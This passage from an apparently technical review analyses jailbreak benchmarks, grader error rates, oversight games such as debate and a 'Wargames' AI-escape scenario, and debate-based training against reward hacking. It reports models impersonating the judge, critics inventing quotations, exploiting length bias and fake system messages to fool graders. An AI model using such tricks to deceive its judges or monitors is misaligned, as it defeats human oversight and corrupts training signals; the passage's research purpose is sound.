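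Across the 18 open targets other than the four outliers, a 1-point increase in the target's logit score lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.4 (standard error 0.4), while the same increase in the attacker's score raises them by about 1.5. The gap account requires the two effects to be equal in size. Among these models, the attacker's ability mattered much more than the target's, and the target's family mattered at least as much as either.

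Results from the smallest targets may understate how much a target's ability protects it, because a very weak model may comply with a request but write an answer too poor for the grader to count as harmful.

The closed models provide the best evidence for the gap account. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for closed reasoning models, which were not used to fit it. All of them outscored every attacker, so low success rates are consistent with the gap account, but strong safety training would also produce them. Developers rarely disclose how much safety training they do, so Panfilov and colleagues could not measure it directly and used the exam score as a stand-in for a target's defences. They suspect that unusual safety training explains the four outliers. The Llama 2 models sometimes refuse even harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained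 against attacks.

The forecast from these fits is also uncertain. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve, using a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. That line gives a human attacker a 31% success rate against a target of equal ability. However, excluding the same four outliers, the medians of the published fits are k = 1.45 and b = 1.23, which would give 77%.

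### Estimating separate effects

Alternatively, researchers can fit the two-way model described earlier to the logit of the success rate, with a separate effect for each attacker and each target. A target's effect then includes both its ability and its safety training. Researchers can compare the effects with exam scores afterwards instead of assuming that ability explains them. The interaction would show whether some attackers do unusually well against particular targets, such as models from their own family.

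*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports that, with prompts combining text and images, the log-odds of a successful attack were 4.27 higher for Pixtral 12B than for GPT-4o, or about 70 times the odds. For Claude 3.5, they were 0.28 lower than for GPT-4o. The effect of switching to text-only prompts depended on the target, raising the log-odds by 2.39 for GPT-4o but lowering them by 1.00 for Qwen VL Plus. A statistical model based only on the difference in general ability between attacker and target could not represent that reversal.

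The choice of request can matter more than either model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 69% of the variance in attempt success came from the harmful behaviour requested. Panfilov and colleagues gave every pair the same 50 requests, so request difficulty cannot explain the differences within their grid. It does affect overall success rates, which were higher for every attacker on a second set of requests. The correlation between attacker ability and success was similar on both sets (0.62 on the second, against 0.67 on HarmBench).

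Evidence from newer models also points to large target effects. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested several frontier models in mid-2026 with the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by an expert. They counted an attack as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five high-risk domains.

| Target | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks |
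|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

Attacker expertise made a large difference against two of the targets and none against the other two. All four targets faced the same attacks, so the differences between rows come from the targets, including any filters their developers had placed around them. More capable models were not reliably more robust. Random attacks produced a larger number of universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 than against its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

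### Grading errors over repeated attempts

If the final grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

With a false-positive rate of 2%, one failed attempt looks like a success 2% of the time. Over 25 failed attempts, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

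Suppose one attack truly succeeds on 10% of requests and another on 50%, and the grader never misses a real success. With 25 attempts each, the measured rates would be about 46% and 70%, a difference of 24 points instead of the real 40. An attack with a true rate of 30% but only one attempt would have a measured rate of 31%, so it would appear weaker than the 10% attack with 25 attempts.

The grader's errors are unlikely to be independent. A grader that misreads one reply to a request may misread similar replies too, which concentrates the false successes on fewer requests. The 40% figure also cannot apply to every target, because the fitted success rate against Llama-2-7B is only 7% for an attacker with a score of 0.50. The grader must have wrongly flagged very few of Llama-2-7B's replies, or made its errors on a few requests. Evasive or incoherent replies are probably harder to grade than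 plain refusals, so a target that gives many of them could look more vulnerable than it is.

A rate near 2% is realistic for a good grader. Timm and colleagues checked theirs against human labels on 600 attempts and found a false-positive rate of 2.3% overall and 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over 25 independent attempts, those rates would produce at least one false success on 44% and 69% of requests where every attempt failed. Their counts are much less exposed to this problem because an attack counted only if it worked on more than 75% of requests, a threshold that a few scattered errors could not reach. The grader also missed 23.6% of real successes, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

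Extra attempts raise the measured success rate even with a perfect grader. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticizes a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method succeeded if any of 392 replies passed, while the second had only one reply. When the researchers sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at least one reply passed for 83% of the requests. A comparison of attacks therefore needs the same number of attempts for each attack and for a control that uses the original request.

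### Audits of the graders

The identity for a judge's pass rate also applies to the measured success rate of a single attempt, with harmful replies in place of correct answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* uses it to show how a grader that is equally accurate on two targets can still make their success rates look different. In its example, the true success rate is 50% for both targets, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader's errors are mostly harmless replies marked as harmful on one target and mostly harmful replies marked as harmless on the other, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%.

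The grader that Panfilov and colleagues used does well on its own validation data. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared it with majority human labels on 596 replies. It was right on 90.1% of them and found 97.4% of the harmful ones, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 16%. Three general-purpose models that Gao also tested as graders had the opposite weakness, missing between 35% and 94% of harmful replies.

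The same HarmBench grader did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 human labels to audit four graders. On samples split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, its accuracy on replies to unmodified requests was as low as 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target, so grading errors can look like an interaction between attacker and target.

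The two audits disagree partly because they sampled different replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. Its finding of near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to doubtful cases. Those cases still decide the result when a single flag counts as a success.

Combining graders did not solve the problem because they often agreed on the wrong answer. Restricting the benchmark to the 41 behaviours that graders handled best raised average accuracy to 70%. Collecting several flagged replies per request also helped. If half of all flags are correct and the errors are independent, three flagged replies give an 88% chance that at least one is a real success.

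Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of grader can change a comparison. They tested eight attack methods on three open models and graded the results three ways, using a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model that followed written criteria. One method had an average success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% with the language model. For one target, 31 of the 50 final replies only restated the request, which avoids the refusal phrases without helping.

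Their 72 published rates form a grid of attack method, target and grader. A new decomposition of the variation gives these shares:

| Source of variation | All three graders | Without phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 38% | 2% |
| Attack method | 13% | 10% |
| Target | 13% | 18% |
| Attack method × grader | 21% | 45% |
| Other interactions and noise | 15% | 25% |

When all three graders are included, the choice of grader accounts for more of the variation than the attack method and target together. Much of the grader's share comes from phrase matching, which is far more lenient than the others. The other two graders have similar averages, 20% and 27%, but disagree about which attacks work. The classifier gave one method 0% against all three targets, while the language model gave it an average of 37%.

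These shares describe whole grading procedures, because the procedures also differed in how they chose among multiple replies. The procedures may also define success differently, so a disagreement between them does not show which one is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check them against.

The same final grader scored every pair in Panfilov and colleagues' grid, so its errors are mixed into the apparent effects of attackers, targets and their combinations, and the grid can't be used to separate them. Zhu describes this limit for any design with a single judge. Re-scoring the saved replies with a second grader would be an easy way to find out how much the grader's errors contribute.

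### The judge inside the attack

In the main grid, the *in-loop judge*, which scores replies during an attack, was usually a copy of the attacker. A more capable attacker therefore also had a more capable judge, and either could have caused its higher success rate.

To separate the attacker's effect from the judge's, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and replaced the in-loop judge, testing two attackers with one of the four attack methods. When the final grader checked all 25 attempts, the success rate was nearly the same whichever judge had guided the attack. When it checked only the attempt that the in-loop judge had ranked highest, success rose with the judge's ability. The more able judges were better at picking out the prompts that had worked, but they did not lead the attacker to write better ones.

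Submitting more attempts thus makes the in-loop judge's errors matter less but gives the final grader more chances to make a false positive. If only one attempt is submitted, a poor in-loop judge can pass over a successful attack, while the final grader has one chance to make a false positive. If all 25 are submitted, the in-loop judge's ranking no longer matters, but the final grader has 25 chances to make a false positive.

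This separation is lost if the same model both guides the attack and grades the result, because the final grader then shares any errors the attack exploited. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using different models where possible, and disclose that their own language-model grader also guided one of the attacks they tested.

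## Debate and other oversight games

A single exam score, like the one in the jailbreak grid, can't show that a model is better at attacking than at resisting attacks. Engels and colleagues therefore rate every model twice, once as an *overseer*, which tries to see through an opponent, and once as an *adversary*, which tries to get past it. They tested 14 models, the strongest of them a version of GPT-4o, in four games:

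- In Debate, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks one.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from the company that built it while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides who won.

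The judge, the villagers, the inspector and the monitor are the overseers.

### Separate ratings for overseers and adversaries

Every overseer plays every adversary, which gives a table of win rates. Engels and colleagues then look for the ratings that best reproduce the table under the Elo formula from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

If the overseer's rating is 1,100 and the adversary's is 1,000, the exponent is −0.25. The overseer should then win 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the games.

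On the logit scale the formula becomes

logit(P) = 0.00576 × (overseer's rating − adversary's rating)

Giving each model a separate rating for each role is the two-way model without its interaction term. In the debate game, 13 models played both roles, so 26 ratings have to summarize 169 win rates.

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every rating in both roles changes none of the predictions. A rating of 1,000 is meaningful only relative to other ratings.

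Engels and colleagues plotted the ratings against general ability, which they measured by Chatbot Arena scores (based on people's votes between chatbots' answers). The slopes differed between games:

| Game | Overseer's slope | Adversary's slope |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | Positive | Near zero |
| **Wargames** | Positive | Near zero |
| **Mafia** | Positive and steeper | Positive |
| **Backdoor Code** | Nearly flat | Steep |

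The gap in *general* ability would determine the outcome only if the two slopes were equal, which they were not in any of the four games. Wang's training runs were also evidence against equal weights. The outcome depends mainly on the judge's ability in Debate and on the adversary's in Backdoor Code.

The flat slope for debaters doesn't show that a judge could resist the same model arguing alone. Each pairing has one adversary model, which argues both sides, so a more persuasive model makes a better case for the true answer as well as the false one. The result also rests on 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of these, BoolQ, the judges' ratings were mostly flat too.

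Debate also has an easier baseline than the other games. Engels and colleagues forecast how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 points ahead in general ability, if developers could use a chain of intermediate overseers. The forecast was 51.7% for Debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. But a judge can win half of all debates by guessing, while random play almost never wins the other games.

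### Working backdoors and hidden ones

In Backdoor Code, the adversary has to meet three conditions. The altered program must still pass its original tests, it must give a wrong output on an input that the adversary names, and the overseer must not flag it. Only the last condition involves the overseer, so

P(adversary wins) = P(backdoor works) × P(overseer misses it, given that it works)

More capable adversaries produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. The steep slope in the table therefore comes from skill at writing code that meets the first two conditions, rather than skill at deception. The backdoors were also simpler than real ones, and many would have been obvious to a person.

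This product does not quite fit the rating formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one overseer misses 20% of working backdoors and another misses 60%. An adversary whose backdoors always work will win 20% of games against the first and 60% against the second, a difference of 1.8 in logits. An adversary whose backdoors work a fifth of the time will win 4% and 12%, a difference of 1.2. A two-way analysis in logits would show an interaction, even though neither overseer is especially weak against either adversary.

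### Judge accuracy in earlier debate experiments

Debate researchers used to ask mainly whether a debate helps the judge reach the right answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common set-up in which only the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but they can show the judge verified quotations from it. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

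Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used hidden passages of this kind in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, whose title states the main result. They made debaters more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping those that scored best with the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the research to tasks such as maths, code and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found weak or no benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gains on the story questions also shrank once judges could read the passage, so some of the original benefit probably came from the quotations rather than from better checking.

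Both studies found that judge accuracy can improve with stronger debaters. But they included only a few models, and Engels and colleagues note that neither explicitly compared different judges. The studies therefore provide more evidence about the effect of the debaters than about how that effect depends on the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar benefit from training debaters instead of selecting their best arguments. It also states that the hope that better debaters will help assumes they get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. If persuasion improved faster than refutation, stronger debaters could make the judge less accurate.

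### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a training method. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

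In the baseline runs, the judge read only the generator's solution. In the debate runs, it also read a critique by the same model in a second role, the critic. The judge gave eight verdicts on each transcript. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Training updated the model in both roles. A final run replaced the judge with the gold label.

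| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Gold label | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on the gold label. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

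They consider what happened after the peak more important. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, but with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without gold labels would not know when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is worth more than the two-point difference suggests.

#### Measuring the judge's decline

Kenton and colleagues measure reward hacking by the fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

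MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP and TN are the same counts for wrong solutions. If a generator solves 60 of 100 problems, and the judge rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the MCC is 0.62.

Wrongful rejections do not cancel wrongful acceptances in the MCC, as they do in the gap between pass rate and accuracy. But the MCC still depends on the generator's accuracy. If the generator solved 90 problems and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the MCC would fall to 0.49 without any exploitation. This dependence cannot explain the late decline in the baseline runs, because accuracy was falling at the time, which would have raised the MCC slightly at these error rates.

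The MCC fell steadily in the baseline runs but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. The judge and the starting generator were the same, so the difference must come from the critic or from the changes in training that it required. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower training may account for some of the delay in hacking, though it would not obviously produce a higher peak.

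In the transcripts of the baseline runs, the generator learned to add remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Since the judge was frozen, the change in the solutions must have made its checking more superficial. In the debate runs, the generator still took mathematical shortcuts late in training, but the critic prevented it from developing the same tricks.

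#### A weakened judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This reduced how much the judge could reason without changing its weights, and so without changing what it had learned. They also tried a rebuttal, in which the generator answers the critique before the judge decides.

With the weakened judge, MCC and accuracy both held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, next best with a critique alone, and worst with neither. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal had given no advantage. The benefit of the rebuttal therefore depended on the judge, which is an interaction between judge and protocol.

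With the rebuttal, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a critique alone, although the MCC was lower from the start. The MCC declined at a similar rate in both cases, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level.

#### Wins between training checkpoints

When a model trains against itself, a constant win rate can mean either that learning has stopped or that both roles are improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues distinguished the two by pairing generators and critics from slightly different stages of one run in a crossed grid, with the generator's stage on one axis and the critic's on the other.

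Later generators won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics won more often against a fixed generator until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and the two showed no clear sign of cycling through strategies.

The judge decided these wins, so the grid shows which model became more convincing, not which became better at mathematics. But accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off at about 40%, so at least part of the generator's earlier progress was probably real.

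### The critic as a third source of exploits

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it exploited the judge's bias towards length, and Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy collapsed. They think the critic has an advantage because it moves second. It can adapt its attack to a finished solution, whereas the generator must write a solution that will survive any attack.

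Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. However, a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error.

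The limits made the game workable but did not make the critic honest. Early in training, the critic often followed its instructions to confirm correct solutions, but later it rarely did. It behaved the same way when prompted instead for the strongest evidence against the solution, so the reward had overridden the instructions. Some late critiques correctly identified steps that the generator had skipped. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether numbers had to be real. With the weakened judge, the critic even invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

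Two more experiments tested whether the critic was failing to find errors or the judge was failing to respond to them. A frozen model produced the solutions, and only the critic was trained, using gold labels. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The critic could evidently learn to recognize errors, so much of the difficulty was in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

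Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of maths problems. The model could already solve most of them, which they think is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. The generator's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

A generator can improve even while the judge is being exploited because, as the research group Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge needs only to be informative on average. Suppose a critic has become so aggressive that the judge accepts just 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training can continue to favour them. A study therefore needs to measure both the generator's accuracy and the judge's errors to detect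 both the improvement and the exploitation.

Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both the generator and the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The generator soon stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, while the critic kept inventing errors. The judge's verdicts were less accurate than with ordinary instructions, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same. A developer who keeps only the generator after training, as Kenton and colleagues intend to, may be able to tolerate some exploitation by the critic. Such exploitation would matter much more in a system that acts on the judge's verdicts.

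### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, examines the judge's verdicts directly, without any training. A generator writes a solution, and a critic from the same model family chooses to agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the generator also defends the solution to the judge with no critic present.

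The study scores judges by *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores. The first combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. The second combines the same shares for rejections and wrong solutions.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 |
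| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +0.140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. In the first three pairings, the critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions.

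The generator was stronger than the judge in every pairing, but two pairings showed no gain. One of two other conditions that distinguished the successful pairings was that the critic classified solutions more accurately than the judge did alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic's advantage was close to zero or slightly negative.

The second was that the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether the judge had itself worked through the solution. In the three successful pairings, it did so in at least 91% of cases when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

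The two conditions failed together in the same two pairings, so the study cannot show whether either alone would be enough. With only five pairings, the pattern may also reflect a broader difference in ability. Extra computation does not explain the gain on code, because adding a second independent generator that defended its own answer did not close the gap.

#### Judge size and instructions

For the first pairing, the researchers re-scored the same transcripts with a larger judge and with simpler instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own check. The table gives macro-F1 for the four combinations of judge and instructions.

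| Judge and instructions | No critic | With critic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

Scores with a critic hardly changed, while scores without one ranged from 0.692 to 0.820. The larger judge was the same model as the critic, so the critic had little to add. The smaller judge did worse alone under the original instructions, which seem to have encouraged it to invent counterexamples. About half of the original 0.140 gain therefore came from instructions that lowered the judge's score when it worked without a critic.

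Credit again depends on the order of changes, because the critic and the larger judge were largely substitutes. From a baseline of the small judge, the original instructions and no critic, switching to the larger judge adds 0.113, and then introducing the critic adds 0.032. In the opposite order, the critic adds 0.141 and the larger judge only 0.004.

Simpler instructions did not help every judge. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, they lowered scores both with and without a critic. Some of the drop may have come from badly formatted verdicts, since the removed instructions had apparently also helped this model produce readable output.

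#### Following a mistaken critic

In a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which added maths problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that three judges had lower recall (the share of cases classified correctly) when the critic was wrong. Recall was 0.875 with a correct critic and 0.466 with a wrong one for Qwen3.5-35B, 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and 0.775 and 0.522 for Qwen3-4B.

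Problems that defeat the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so the critic did not necessarily cause the whole drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were often just approving the critic's opinion. This seems to conflict with the transcript review, in which the Qwen3.5-35B judge appeared to verify almost everything. A judge may check only superficially and end up agreeing with the critic. A shared model family could make this worse if the critic and judge overlook the same errors.

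The maths results also show that the measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution with no further argument, 0.682 after seeing only the generator's defence, and 0.746 after a debate. The defence alone made the judge less accurate, and debate only restored its score to about the no-argument level.

A reader's objection to macro-F1 does not explain the result on code. The objection was that macro-F1 rewards judges for a balanced mix of verdicts, which could favour debate even if both judges were guessing. For the main Qwen pairing on code, Elasky and colleagues calculated that random verdicts in the same proportions would produce a macro-F1 difference of only about 0.01. The critic also raised the judge's balanced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points.

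Faulty gold labels can make a debate look harmful when it is not. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The group traced the increase to errors in the task descriptions and tests. One description called for a series covering every day in a range, inclusive, but the test required one day fewer. Programs that followed the description failed the test, so the judge was counted as wrong for accepting them. An automated review later found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

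### Optimizing the generator and critic separately

When one model trains in both roles, the generator and critic change together, so their effects are hard to separate. Arcadia Alignment avoided this by selecting outputs instead of training the model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every combination. The researchers could then optimize either role by favouring the solutions or critiques that did best with the judge, without generating anything new.

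They set the strength of selection by imagining n random draws, with replacement, from a pool of N and keeping the best. An item that ranks r-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(r / N)^n − ((r − 1) / N)^n

The best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and about an 18% chance with ten. Setting the number of draws, n, separately for solutions and critiques gives a grid in which each role's optimization varies independently.

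On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the critic's most effective arguments made almost no further difference on these problems, or on grid puzzles and formal proofs.

The effect of stronger critique selection varied across the ten programming problems. It helped on five, because the better critiques contained a working counterexample. On another, no critique in the pool had found one, so selection could only favour more persuasive arguments and made the result worse. The estimates also became noisier as selection grew stronger, so a small overall benefit remains possible.

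Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the critic must train alongside the generator, after frozen critics did no better than no critic in their preliminary training runs. Both results may be right for their own conditions. Selection can only choose among solutions that the original model already writes, whereas training can make a rare trick common and spread it to every problem, as it did with the generator's impersonation of the judge. A fixed critic may therefore cope with the mistakes in an existing pool but fail against tricks that appear only later in training. Nobody has yet compared fixed and trained critics under both selection and training with the same models, problems and judge.

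## Where to spend mitigation effort

When a generator trains against a frozen judge, any rise in the false-positive rate comes from changes in the generator. But the easiest fix may be to change the judge. Zhou's generator learned to write more convincing mistakes, and having the judge commit to its own answer first stopped nearly all of them from passing, without retraining the generator.

The shares of variance also don't show how to divide a mitigation budget. The judge accounted for 96% of the variation in Wang's grid because the four judges differed so much from one another, and that figure doesn't measure how much a better judge would cost. The grid compared two sizes of generator and included none that a developer had trained to avoid exploits, so the generator's 1% share doesn't show that work on the generator would be wasted.

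### Equal proportional cuts help equally

The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is

wrongly accepted = (1 − accuracy) × FPR

The total is the product of the two factors, so halving either one halves the total. Money should therefore go first to whichever factor is cheaper to cut by a given proportion.

If a generator gets 40% of its answers wrong and the judge accepts 10% of those, 40 of every 1,000 answers are wrongly accepted. The prices and effects below are invented.

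| Option | Price | Effect | Wrongly accepted per 1,000 | Price per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Train the generator further** | $6,000 | Error rate falls from 40% to 30% | 30 | $600 |
| **Fine-tune the judge** | $4,000 | FPR falls from 10% to 5% | 20 | $200 |
| **Both** | $10,000 | Both | 15 | $400 |

The generator's improvement is twice the judge's in percentage points but half the judge's in proportion, so the money is better spent on the judge. Once the judge is fixed, training the generator removes only 5 more errors per 1,000, at a cost of $1,200 per error removed.

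The formula leaves out the extra 100 correct answers per 1,000 that a better generator produces, which may be worth paying for. A judge can also lower its FPR simply by rejecting more answers, right or wrong, so a fair comparison sets each judge's pass mark to accept the same share of correct answers. The formula also omits running costs. A larger judge that adds one cent per answer costs more than the $4,000 fine-tuning after 400,000 answers.

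Zhou uses the same product, measured before training, as a risk score for exploitation. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, against 65% for Qwen3-4B, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy later grew less than Qwen's. In Wang's first eight pairs, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the plateau, compared with 0.76 for AUC, but eight pairs that share models are weak evidence.

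### When the generator adapts

The rule assumes that a developer can reduce one factor while the other stays constant, and that the reduction lasts. Continued training can violate both assumptions, as Wang's results for the 0.5B generator show. The generator's accuracy on held-out problems started at 33%.

| Judge | FPR before training | FPR in steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
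| Llama-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Replacing the Llama judge with Qwen-3B appears to cut the FPR by 41% before training, but by only about 5% after. In the invented example, fine-tuning the judge has to remove about 7 of the 40 errors, or 17%, to match the generator option's price of $600 per error. A 41% cut would easily justify the money, but a 5% cut would not. Switching to Qwen-7B cuts the FPR by 64% before training and still by 48% after. Accuracy also depended on the judge, so the two factors did not vary independently.

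Repairing a single flaw is especially fragile. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had taken hold first, another replaced it after a short delay. Their analysis suggests how far a repair has to go. Under GRPO, a trick gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the generator's average answer. The expected push towards a trick is proportional to

p × (f − q) / √(q × (1 − q))

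where p is how often the generator produces the trick, f is how often the judge accepts it, and q is how often the judge accepts the starting generator's answers overall.

In one run, Lyu and colleagues expected fake system messages to replace a blocked trick. The judge accepted these messages on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the generator's answers overall, so the messages had almost no advantage and never spread. A repair may therefore be good enough even if f stays above zero, as long as f falls below q for every trick the generator might produce. This is harder on difficult problems because the judge accepts fewer answers to them. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and over 60% of answers to easy ones.

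### What each option acts on

| Option | Acts on | Pays when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger judge** | FPR | It is better at telling this generator's right answers from its wrong ones | Fooled fraction of 0.37 with Qwen-7B, against 0.82 with Qwen-3B, in Wang's runs |
| **Panel** | FPR | The judges make different mistakes | Zhou's unanimous panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers |
| **Judge that commits first** | FPR | The judge can solve the task | FPR of 0.012, against 0.719 with an instruction to recompute, in Zhou's test |
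| **Critic** | FPR and what the generator learns | The critic finds errors the judge misses, and the judge checks its claims | About 45% of the gain from gold labels in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues |
| **Stricter tests** | FPR | One trick passes many tasks, or the score itself is the product | Only 0.20 points better on new tasks in Zhang's runs |
| **Less optimization** | The rise in FPR | Gold labels can show when quality peaks | An 8B story-writing generator peaked around step 130 and then declined |
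| **Training the generator not to exploit** | Attempts | A monitor can recognize the exploits | Attempts fell from 51.5% to 2.1% of runs in the Qwen Team's experiment |

Stopping early takes little effort, but choosing when to stop is difficult. A developer who stops when the false-positive rate starts to climb may stop before the generator's training accuracy peaks. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 before that peak.

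Monitors also produce false positives. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of honest outputs. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are exploits and the monitor catches 16 of them, it will also flag 49 of the 980 honest outputs. About three-quarters of the penalties will then fall on honest work. A monitor like this is more useful when exploits are common or when a person reviews its flags.

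*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a monitor against a model that searches for outputs that exploit the reward model. The monitor learns to recognize these outputs from the reward model's internal activity. During training, outputs that look like exploits receive less reward.

### Training judges on adversarial examples

Zhao and colleagues trained their hardened judges, the Master reward models, on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences from GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step solutions, which were labelled as wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten responses in the test.

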